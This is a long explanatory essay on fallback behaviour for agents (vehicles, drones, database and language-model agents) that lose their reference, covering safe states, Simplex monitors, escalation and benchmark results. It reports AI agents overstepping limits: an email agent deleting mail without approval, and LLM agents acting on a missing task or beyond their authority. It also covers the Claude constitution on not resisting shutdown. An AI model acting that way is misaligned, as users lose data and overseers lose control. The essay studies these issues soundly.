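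The agent copied mistakes just as faithfully. When the demonstrator showed a wrong order and then left, the agent kept repeating it and losing points. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with demonstrators that were almost always right, and suggest also training with unreliable ones. Their agents could rely on the last demonstration for so long because the correct order never changed within an episode, which means a was zero in the earlier formula.

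In a small, simple landscape, agents that trained for longer stopped needing the demonstrator. They learned to find the order by trial and error, which agents that had never had a demonstrator failed to do. Cook (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, built on such results and found that skills accumulated over successive generations of agents when the agents balanced learning from others with learning alone. But *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) reports a score of about zero on the same measure when the expert was hidden after 50 steps, because the agents had gained nothing from the expert even while it was visible.

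### What happens when the time runs out

Coasting works for seconds, or minutes at most, and then the agent needs another strategy. A person walking at 1.5 m/s could be 270 metres away by the 180-second limit that Ye and colleagues set, which would make the place they were last seen almost useless as a guide.

The time limit must also leave room for what the agent does when it expires. Suppose a remote operator is driving a car at 20 m/s and the link fails just after the operator has checked that the next 120 metres are clear. Braking at 2.8 m/s², the car needs about 71 metres to stop. It can therefore hold its speed for the other 49 metres, or about 2.4 seconds, before it must start braking. If a designer based the limit only on the length of typical outages, they might choose five seconds, and the car would stop 51 metres past the checked stretch.

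Limits on what an agent may do usually stay valid longer than targets. A pilot's stick command is out of date within seconds, but a user's order to wait for approval is usually as valid an hour later as when it was given. An agent that has lost contact with its user but remembers such an order has little reason to stop following it, since waiting only delays its work. Yue's email agent couldn't do this because it had lost the order itself.

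## The case for stopping in a safe state

An agent that remembers an order to wait can follow it. People who favour stopping think an agent should also wait in most cases where it loses its reference, even without such an order, because its permission to act depended on that reference. For example, a remotely driven car may move because someone is watching the road through its cameras, and that reason is gone if the picture freezes. They argue that the agent then lacks the information or the authority to continue, and often both, so it should do only what safety requires.

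Stopping also keeps more choices open. A user can restart an agent a minute after it stops needlessly, but may never recover a thousand emails it needlessly deleted. Designers can also test stopping more thoroughly than continuing. They can't test a driving system in every kind of traffic, but it is much easier to test whether it brakes to a stop in its lane.

### What makes a state safe

A safe state is a set of conditions that the agent can reach and then maintain. The agent must be able to get there with the sensors and controls that still work, without doing serious harm on the way. It can maintain the state if it always has some action that keeps it within those conditions, whatever its surroundings are likely to do. For example, being parked off the road with the brake on is a safe state for a car only if its sensors still work well enough to get it there.

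A hovering drone meets the definition of a safe state only for a while, so hovering is a pause before the drone reaches a lasting one. Suppose its battery will last 12 more minutes, home is 2,400 metres away, and it flies at 10 m/s. The flight home takes four minutes and landing takes one, so the drone can hover for seven. If it hovers longer, it can't get home and has to land wherever it can.

| Agent | Effect of halting at once | Safe state | How long it lasts |
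|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot arm | The arm stops, but may drop what it holds | Still, with brakes on and the load secure | Indefinitely |
| Car in a live lane | An obstacle appears in traffic | Parked off the road | Until someone moves it |
| Hovering drone | It stays in place | Landed on clear ground | Indefinitely |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | It loses lift and falls | Landed, after circling if necessary | Indefinitely once landed |
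| Software agent changing a database | Some records are new and others old | All changes finished or all undone | Indefinitely |

Even for the arm, the easiest case, designers have to choose how it stops. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for electrical equipment on machines, distinguishes between cutting the power at once, braking under power before cutting it, and stopping with the power left on. Leaving the power on may be safer if the arm's gripper needs it to hold a heavy part.

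If an agent moving £100 between two accounts in a database stops after taking the money out of the first, the £100 is missing. Databases prevent this with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent put both steps in one transaction, it can safely disconnect, because the database then undoes the first step. But it shouldn't pause with the transaction open, because the database may be blocking other programs from both accounts until the transaction ends. If the agent saved each step separately, it has to finish or reverse the transfer before stopping.

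### Switching while the safe state is still within reach

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a general design for this, called Simplex. It pairs a controller that performs well but is too complicated for engineers to verify with one that performs less well but is simple enough for them to trust. The complicated controller normally runs the machine, but a monitor switches to the simple one before the machine reaches a condition from which the simple one couldn't recover.

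Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from practice. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller used control laws from the older 747. The aircraft can benefit from the new software as long as it stays within conditions that the old control laws can handle.

The small control system from the previous section, in which an error of x becomes 1.2 × x + command at the next step, shows why the timing matters. Suppose the motor is weak, so the command can't exceed 1 in either direction. Without a correction, an error of 5 would grow by 0.2 × 5 = 1 at the next step, so just holding it steady takes the largest possible command. The simple controller can reduce the error only while it is below 5, and no other controller can reduce it beyond that point.

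| Error when the simple controller takes over | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.14 |
| 5.0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 5.5 | 5.60 | 5.72 | 5.86 |

An error that starts at 4.5 reaches zero in 13 steps, but one that starts at 5.5 grows forever, even though the same controller gives the best possible command every time.

The monitor also has to switch controllers before the error reaches 5, because the complicated controller may give one more bad command before the next check. At worst, that command pushes by 1 in the wrong direction, so the monitor has to switch once 1.2 × x + 1 exceeds 5, which happens at an error x of about 3.3. If the monitor waits until the error is 4, a single bad command can raise the error to 5.8, and the system can't recover.

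A late switch has the same effect on a car. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor switches to the brakes with 45 metres left, a quarter of a second too late, the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

Simplex can catch the effects of a silent reference loss because its monitor checks the machine's current state, regardless of what caused it. For example, a small program outside Yue's email agent could have blocked every deletion that lacked a recorded approval. But the boundary of the safe states can be hard to draw. "No deletion without approval" is easy to check, while whether a car can still stop safely depends on what everyone around it does next.

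### What drones do when the link fails

Drone autopilots let the operator choose in advance among several ways to stop. PX4's options after losing the pilot's radio control include holding position, returning, landing and switching off the motors. Its most drastic option, flight termination, shuts down all the controllers and moves the outputs to preset positions, which can release a parachute. By default, PX4 treats radio control as lost after half a second, holds position for five seconds and then flies home. A separate setting covers loss of the data link to a ground station, and by default PX4 does nothing when that link is lost.

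ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, also sends a multicopter home by default when the pilot's radio fails. The operator can instead set it to land on the spot or retrace its path. ArduPilot treats aeroplanes differently because they can't hover. If the pilot was flying by hand, the aeroplane by default circles after 1.5 seconds without a signal and flies home after five. If it was on a programmed mission, it continues the mission.

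The amount an agent moves is a poor measure of how cautious its fallback is. Flying home takes a drone longer than landing on the spot, and it requires a working position estimate and a clear route. But it can be safer, because the ground below could be a river or a crowd, while the pilot has already used the launch point and probably knows it is clear. If a PX4 drone has also lost its position estimate, it can't find home, so it descends where it is.

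PX4 also has a safeguard close to Sha's rule. The autopilot estimates how long the battery will last and how long the flight home would take, and the operator can set it to return as soon as the remaining battery time falls below the time needed to get home. A fixed battery threshold is cruder. On a drone that flies for 20 minutes on a full charge, the final 7% lasts 84 seconds, enough to cover only 840 metres at 10 m/s.

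### How an automated car stops

Standards for automated driving call a car's safe state a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, says the form it takes depends on the place and the fault. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner might stop immediately. The usual definition, from the engineering body SAE, requires only that the condition reduce the risk of a crash. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors based on Environmental and Vehicle Conditions* (2019) points out that this definition has no criteria for judging whether a particular stop is good enough. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) classifies the ways of reaching a minimal risk condition and sets minimum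 requirements for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car by themselves at up to 130 km/h, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions. When such a system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over. It must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but after a severe failure it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

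The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². From 130 km/h, stopping at that rate takes 9 seconds and 163 metres. The car must stop in the place that offers "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances". This could be an emergency lane or the hard shoulder, but the regulation also allows the slowest lane of traffic or the lane the car is already in.

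The car may have to change lanes to reach the shoulder, and the regulation allows a little more risk to others in this case than in an ordinary lane change. In an ordinary change, the car must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s² or leave a gap of less than one second. In a minimum risk manoeuvre, the braking limit is 3.7 m/s², and the gap may shrink to half a second if the car is moving towards the shoulder or a slower lane. The car usually has to wait three seconds before changing lanes, but may go earlier if, for instance, the shoulder is about to end.

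Systems that can't change lanes in this way may not drive faster than 60 km/h, presumably because stopping in the lane is so dangerous on a fast road. A driver approaching at 130 km/h, who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², needs about 181 metres to avoid a stationary car. In fog or round a bend, the driver may not see the car from that far away.

The regulation also applies Sha's principle about timing. If the system will have to stop driving at a predictable point, such as its motorway exit, it must request that the driver take over early enough for the car to stop before that point even if no one responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking, so the request has to come at least 524 metres before the exit.

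Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off and the car isn't allowed to move again without manual input. The driver can use the system again only after restarting the engine, so it can't resume on its own even if it detects that the problem has passed.

### The rules of 2026 and stops in unsafe places

Regulation 157 assumes that there is a driver to ask, but a wider set of rules covers cars with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted these rules in June 2026 and expected them to take effect in about a month. Regulation 185, the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale, can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. According to a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them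 do.

Regulation 185 determines when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition" but leaves open how it gets there and where it ends up, according to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance written by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Under the proposed guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples given range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space.

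The new rules distinguish features that rely on a human to take over from features that don't. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering body SAE objected to draft guidance that let the second group meet a lower standard. SAE's replacement text has both groups aim to stop in a safe place, in compliance with traffic rules, when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group then dropped a different passage on this subject because the group had not fully explored how the two kinds of features would differ in their fallbacks.

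That autumn, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed separate rules for two kinds of failed handover, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. If the system asked the user to take over and the user wasn't ready when the time ran out, the car would have to fall back to a mitigated risk condition. If the user asked for control and then didn't take it, the car could keep driving. The difference makes sense because nothing in the second case suggests that the system can't cope. The UK also suggested considering rules for cars that expect help from a remote operator and don't get it.

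Another dispute is over which stops a manufacturer must report. Annex 3 of the regulation requires a report of any "ADS failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when necessary" (ADS stands for automated driving system). Suppose a car stops, as required, just beyond a blind bend. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on how to interpret this item, argues that the text requires no report when a car achieves the condition in an unsafe place, and adds that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. According to SAE, the text also requires no report when the car achieves the condition but comes into conflict with other road users in the process.

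SAE's reading fits the wording, because the item covers a failure to achieve the condition, and a car stopped in its lane can have achieved it. But a car must aim for a safe place, and if it doesn't reach one, the authorities may hear about it only if something else makes the event reportable, such as an injury or a damaged car that needs towing. This gap in reporting matters more under these rules than under a conventional vehicle standard. In a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the working group's co-chair explains that the rules rely more on safety management and reports from the road than on strict tests with a pass mark.

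Reports of bad stops would also help to settle whether stopping is the right policy. In the earlier comparison between stopping and returning to the default goal, q was the share of losses after which carrying on is dangerous, H the harm it then does, and C the cost of a needless stop. That comparison assumed that stopping itself never causes a crash. If a share r of stops does cause one, equally bad, then stopping is better only if

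r < q − (1 − q) × C / H.

Suppose a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, and carrying on leads to a crash in ten of every 10,000 cases where a car loses what it was following. Stopping is then worthwhile only if it causes a crash in about nine in 10,000 cases or fewer. Regulators can't estimate how often stopping causes a crash from a count of cars that failed to stop. In September 2026, a UK paper still listed reporting after a mitigated risk condition as having open questions.

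### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and responded by moving the car out of traffic.

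The manoeuvre that seriously injured someone was of a kind that follows many reference losses, although the robotaxi had not lost a leader or a user. In its recall notice that November, Cruise told US regulators that its cars might try to pull over after a crash when they should stay still. It estimated that, without a software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that rare is very hard to find through test driving.

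Defenders of stopping can reply that the car had already stopped, and that the dragging began when it moved again. This is a good reply, but it doesn't answer the designers' reasoning, which was the same as that behind Regulation 157: a car in a live lane is a hazard, so it should get to the side if it can. The problem was that pulling over safely requires much more information about the surroundings than staying put does. The system has to establish that nobody is under the car or in its way, and there is particular reason to doubt its data just after a collision. When the sensor data is in doubt, the better choice is probably the safe state that depends least on it, even if another would be safer once reached.

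The new global rules take this approach after a collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade body for carmakers, quotes a draft duty of "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. It objects that the duty seems to rely on an officer arriving almost immediately, which often doesn't happen in the United States. If the car has stopped on a railway crossing, waiting half an hour for an officer would be dangerous.

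Under the draft guidance for Regulation 185, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a manufacturer may comply with an officer's instructions by having someone intervene remotely or by letting the officer drive the car. A remote operator could also help before any officer arrives, but only if the link works and the operator can see what is under the car. Without such help, a stopped car can stay in the way for a long time. Robotaxis that stopped in large numbers in San Francisco and Wuhan blocked streets.

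### When a language model should stop

Stopping is less risky for most language-model agents than for a car, which can be hit from behind. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes how they should behave and why. It recommends stopping in two situations that resemble losing a leader, user or instruction.

In the first case, the model still receives instructions but has strong evidence that the authority behind them is no longer legitimate. For instance, someone may have stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and be running it elsewhere. Claude should then withdraw its help and aim to become "safely passive and non-participatory". The same applies if Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive anyone, sabotage work, copy itself to another computer, or resist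 being shut down or retrained.

These limits restrict how much a model does in the fallback. A model that concluded its overseers were corrupt and set out to stop them would be acting on its own judgement when nobody could correct it. If a passive model is wrong about its overseers, they lose some work. Anthropic accepts that the model will also stay passive when it is right and could have prevented harm.

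In the second, more ordinary situation, Claude notices during a long task that no human is aware the process is still running, or that activity keeps growing around a settled question. According to the constitution, it is good in such cases to "bring the work to an orderly close", or at least to seek human attention before continuing. For example, if two agents have finished a report but keep sending each other small corrections all night, one of them could save the current version, note what remains uncertain and end the exchange.

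Stopping safely may take a few more actions, as in the database example. An agent that stops halfway through a transfer is inactive but not in a safe state. Its authority to take these extra actions should still be narrow, or it could justify hours of further work as preparation for stopping. A reasonable limit is to allow only steps that leave existing work consistent and undo nothing a person has approved.

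Both passages rely on the model to notice its situation and then act as its training intended. A designer can add a simpler safeguard outside the model, such as a program that withdraws the agent's permission to change files or databases once no person has checked in for an hour. Sha's point about timing applies here too, so the program has to let any change in progress finish, or reverse it, before it cuts the agent off.

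## The case for asking a human

An agent that stops leaves its task unfinished, and somebody has to decide what happens to that task. An agent that returns to its default goal or coasts avoids the delay, but it has to guess what the missing leader or user would want now. Supporters of escalation argue that the agent should ask someone with authority, because only such a person can say what should replace the lost leader, user or instruction.

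An agent with good information still needs to ask for permission. Yue's email agent could read every message in the inbox and may have judged correctly which ones were junk, but it had no permission to delete them. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for customer-service agents, separates facts from permission for this reason. If an agent needs to know why a customer wants to cancel something, the customer's answer supplies a fact but doesn't authorize the cancellation. A program outside the agent then shows the customer the exact action and its consequences, and the agent can go ahead only if the customer confirms. Each confirmation covers one action, and the customer has to confirm again if that action changes.

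### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that continuing is acceptable, H the harm if it isn't, and D the cost of waiting for an answer. An agent that continues causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. An agent that asks, and gets a correct answer, costs its user D. Asking is therefore better when

(1 − p) × H > D.

Suppose an agent is 95% sure that its user no longer needs an email, and a question takes the user half a minute to answer. If the agent wrongly archives the email, the user spends two minutes finding it again, but if the agent wrongly and permanently deletes it, the user spends ten hours redoing the work.

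| | Archive | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a mistake (H) | 2 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Cost of a question (D) | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Expected harm of continuing when p is 95% | 0.1 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The agent should ask if p is below | 75% | 99.92% |

The agent should archive without asking but ask before deleting, even when it is equally sure about both. One question can also cover many actions. If the agent wants to archive 1,000 emails and is wrong about 5% of them, the user will spend 100 minutes looking for the missing ones, so it is well worth first sending the user a list that takes five minutes to check.

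Sometimes nobody answers. Let r be the chance that someone answers in time, and F the cost of what happens otherwise. The expected cost of asking is then

r × D + (1 − r) × F.

Suppose the user answers 80% of the time. If the agent leaves the email alone when there is no answer, and the clutter is equivalent to losing five minutes of the user's time, the expected loss from asking is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 minutes. If the agent instead deletes the email when there is no answer, F is 30.5 minutes (the expected harm plus the wasted wait), and the expected loss from asking is 6.5 minutes. The difference comes entirely from what the agent does when nobody replies.

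### How an agent can decide when to ask

To use this rule, an agent needs a good estimate of p. An agent that puts p at 99.95% when the true figure is 95% will delete the email without asking, because it expects 0.3 minutes of harm instead of 30.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) proposes KnowNo, a method for robots that corrects for this kind of overconfidence. A language model suggests several next actions and gives each a probability. To check how far these probabilities can be trusted, the designers first collect some tasks with known answers and look at the probability the model gave to the right action in each.

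Suppose they have 19 such tasks and want the robot's shortlist to include the right action 90% of the time. They take the second-lowest of the 19 probabilities, say 0.25, as the cut-off. In a new task, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25. If the new task resembles the old ones, the probability of its right action is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it falls below the cut-off two times in 20.

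The robot acts when only one action is left on the shortlist and asks the person to choose when several are left. For example, if someone asks it to fetch a bowl and the model gives the metal bowl 0.55 and the plastic one 0.35, both stay on the list and the robot asks which one the person means. If the model gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot fetches the metal bowl.

The 90% figure holds only if new tasks resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, and a reference loss can easily make them different. For example, if the designers set the cut-off using complete instructions and the robot then loses part of one, its shortlist may contain only one action, the wrong one.

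*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies an expected-cost rule like the one above to language models. A smaller model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and passes the task to a stronger model when doing so has the higher expected value. The paper proves a bound on the losses, and this bound again depends on how accurate the estimates are. Handing over the task helps when it is difficult, but a stronger model has no more authority than the weaker one to say what an absent user wants.

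An agent that can't estimate p may have to learn by experience, which is dangerous when a single mistake can do permanent harm. Most learning algorithms essentially try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. If each of 1,000 experiments carries a 0.1% risk of disaster, the agent has about a 37% chance of getting through them all without one.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor what to do, and look for conditions that guarantee the agent avoids irreparable harm.

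The follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to doing the task well. The guarantee still requires a lot of experience if situations vary in many ways, because the bound on lost reward worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Both results assume a mentor is available to ask. An agent that has lost its user may have lost its mentor too, and then it needs a second person with authority over the task.

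### Whether language models ask

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, replaced the task description given to language-model agents with "xxxx" partway through a task. They left everything else in place, including the record of earlier actions. The prompt explicitly allowed the agents to ask a question instead of acting. The three test environments were simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. For three of the five models, the table gives the share of responses that asked for the missing task.

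| Model | Household | Science | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.7% | 63.3% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.5% | 56.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 10.7% | 6.1% | 0.4% |

In nearly all the other responses, the models simply took another action. Some noted that the task was missing and carried on anyway.

The models were much more likely to act when the situation made the next step obvious. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the next step was obvious (for instance, when it had just picked something up and reached a shelf), but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. This is a problem for agents that lose an instruction in the middle of a job, because a half-finished job usually has an obvious next step. Liu and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. As they trained seven models on examples of completed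 tasks, the models relied less and less on the words of the task and more on the current situation.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested agents that still had their instructions but had to work out how far their permission went. In one pair of scenarios, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the agent can move a thumbnail to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or delete it permanently. All ten models were less willing to act when an action couldn't be undone, by 17 to 63 percentage points. So they take H into account to some extent, as the expected-cost rule requires.

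But those figures describe how the models judged an action that someone else had proposed. When they had to carry out the task with simulated tools, every model paused to ask less often. One model asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when acting. A developer who tests a model only by asking whether it would check with the user first will overestimate how often it checks.

The models did far better with explicit rules. Three of them almost perfectly followed a written policy that settled each case. Designers could therefore write down which actions need approval instead of relying on the model's judgement. This works only while the model still has the rule, and Yue's order to wait was a rule of this kind.

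Agents also complete far fewer tasks when they fail to ask for information they need. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), leading models passed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Agents that asked exceeded their authority less often, although this may be partly because cautious models both ask more and overstep less.

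Asking a human seems to help less when an agent has lost a constraint than when it has lost its goal. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise the success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but would do little to stop agents from violating constraints. Agents did worse on constraints when context was missing than when it was ambiguous, and clarification narrowed that gap by only 0.1 points, to 33.6 points. One likely reason is that agents often don't notice that a constraint is missing, so they don't ask about it.

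Making models ask more often isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask when necessary either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. *LHAW* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs where it asked anything, while Gemini models more often asked too little. The most common fault overall was putting several questions into one.

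Training can improve when an agent asks questions and what it asks. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear instructions. On programming tasks, the trained model in *Asking What Matters* (2026) matched GPT-5's results with fewer questions (an average of 3.0 instead of 5.1) by concentrating on relevant ones that the user could answer.

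### OpenAI's rules for pausing

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says that before a long task, the model and user should agree on which steps the model may take, how much it may spend or change, and when it must stop for approval. If the task needs more than that, the model should ask, even if it thinks the extra step would benefit the user.

In one example, a user tells the model to book a business trip to London. The model first confirms the dates, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations. In another, a user asks it to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Under the expected-cost rule, this lowers H enough that one question is sufficient.

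Two further provisions would help when an agent loses what it was following. Every agreement must include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops acting until the user confirms a new agreement. OpenAI also wants the agreement recorded in a structured form, with fields such as the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the surrounding software can enforce it. The software could then block a deletion even after compaction has removed the user's words from the model's context.

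The same document warns against asking too often, because users who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. If a user wrongly approves a share w of the harmful actions, asking prevents only (1 − w) × (1 − p) × H of harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* accordingly says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

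These passages come from the October 2025 version. The main changes in the August 2026 update, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), concern other subjects, such as how models should relate to teenagers. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models didn't yet fully behave as the document describes.

### Handing control back to a driver

The argument so far assumes that the person asked can answer well. But a driver who has been watching a film may need several seconds just to understand what is happening on the road.

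The United Nations' Regulation 157, on cars that drive themselves on motorways, requires the car to keep checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, even before it asks them to take over. The car needs at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, from the last 30 seconds. If they are missing, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over.

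This request is called a transition demand. The car gives a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and its screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving. Within four seconds the warning must become more intense and, if the car is moving, include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. The driver normally takes over by holding the wheel, and the system must also confirm that the driver is paying attention, for example by checking that they are looking at the road.

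The car keeps driving in the meantime. It may slow down, but it generally shouldn't stop until it begins the minimum risk manoeuvre, at least ten seconds after the demand. With the longest intervals allowed, a car whose driver fell asleep would travel for at least 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, before that manoeuvre began. This is acceptable only because the system can still drive for that long.

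Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take over from a self-driving car, but not all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car at 70 mph and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took about 26 seconds. These times measure only how quickly people took the controls, which they may have done before they understood the traffic.

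### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to take over. The times below come from the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

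| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other says that they have lost the speeds |
| 45 seconds | The second co-pilot starts calling the captain |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end |

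All 228 people on board died. The speed readings were at first wrong for no more than about a minute, but by the time they were correct again, the aircraft was already stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the co-pilot at the controls mostly kept it raised.

The BEA found that the crew probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speeds disagreed but did not display a message saying so. The screens listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, which looked like separate faults. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the report, investigators attributed the first excessive control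 movements to startle and emotional shock.

The second co-pilot then escalated the problem to the captain, who had more authority and experience but hadn't seen how it began. He would have had to question the co-pilots to diagnose it, and there was no time for that.

In earlier incidents with faulty speed readings, other crews had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, so better pilots might not have coped either. The BEA criticized the design's assumption that a surprised crew can always steady the aircraft and quickly find the right procedure. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports that a Paris appeals court convicted both companies in May 2026 and held them "solely and entirely responsible". Both said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

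The main difference from Regulation 157 is timing. The car has to keep driving for at least ten seconds after its request unless there is a severe failure, while the A330's autopilot disconnected as it alerted the crew. An autopilot can't fly normally without airspeed readings, but pilots have a procedure for this fault that relies on pitch and engine thrust. A future system might be able to hold suitable pitch and thrust itself while the crew worked out what was wrong. Keeping the last settings wouldn't have worked on the A330, because its engines were turning at 84% and level flight needed 95%.

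### Asking early and waiting safely

Supporters of escalation can reply that the handover on Air France 447 was badly designed. The autopilot handed over control without giving the crew a warning, an explanation or time to prepare. A better design would ask before the decision became urgent, explain the problem, and keep the agent in a safe state until someone replied.

How early an agent has to ask depends on how long it can wait. The drone in the earlier example could hover for seven minutes before it had to fly home. If its operator needed two minutes to assess the situation and reply, the drone would have to ask within the first five. An email agent that plans to delete files overnight should ask in the afternoon, while its user is still awake.

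The message should state what the agent has lost, what it proposes to do and what can't be undone. For example, the agent could write, "I no longer have your instructions about deleting emails. May I permanently delete the 40 on this list?" That is a better question than "Continue?" for somebody who has been away for an hour. The message should also ask for one decision at a time. In Pochampally's experiments, a plain "yes" settled simple requests for permission 97.5% of the time, but worked much less reliably when the agent had mixed several kinds of question.

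Some losses leave no time to ask. A car that can no longer detect the road can't wait for a remote operator, who may already be busy with other cars. Even when there is time, asking isn't enough by itself. The agent needs a safe state to hold until the answer comes, or at least a safe way to continue, as a car has during a transition demand. It also needs a time limit and a plan for when it runs out. If the agent treats silence as permission, an absent user will in effect approve everything it asks about. For an email agent, the safe choice is to leave the emails where they are until somebody answers, even if that takes a week.

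## Is the default goal still safe once the reference is gone? Evidence from cars

An email agent can wait a week for an answer, but a car that loses its leader on a motorway has to respond within about a second. Ordinary adaptive cruise control returns the car to its set speed. Defenders of this design see the leader only as a cap on speed. They argue that the car's sensors and brakes work as well without a leader as with one, so the set speed is as safe as it was before.

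Critics think the leader was also protecting the car behind it. The leader's driver was watching the road and would have braked for a queue, and the car behind would have braked in response, even if its own sensors had missed the queue. The leader had also just driven over the road between the two vehicles, which is good evidence that it was clear. The car loses both protections when the leader moves away, and the leader may have moved away to avoid an obstacle.

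Tesla's settings in early 2018 somewhat supported the critics' view. Autopilot, which combined cruise control and automatic steering, warned drivers who took their hands off the wheel. According to the NTSB, above 45 mph on a motorway the warning came after three minutes if there was a vehicle ahead, but after two if there wasn't. Tesla presumably considered inattention less risky behind a leader.

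### Culver City, January 2018

A Tesla with Autopilot on was driving in a carpool lane in Culver City when it hit a fire truck that stood diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. The NTSB reconstructed the last 15 seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 to 8 | The Tesla speeds up from 9 to 18 mph behind one vehicle |
| 7 to 4 | It holds 21 mph behind another, larger vehicle, while the gap shrinks from 45 to 33 metres |
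| 4 to 3 | The larger vehicle moves right to go around the fire truck |
| 3 to 0 | The Tesla accelerates towards its set speed of 80 mph |
| 0.49 | The software detects a stationary object and warns the driver |
| 0 | The Tesla hits the truck at 30.9 mph |

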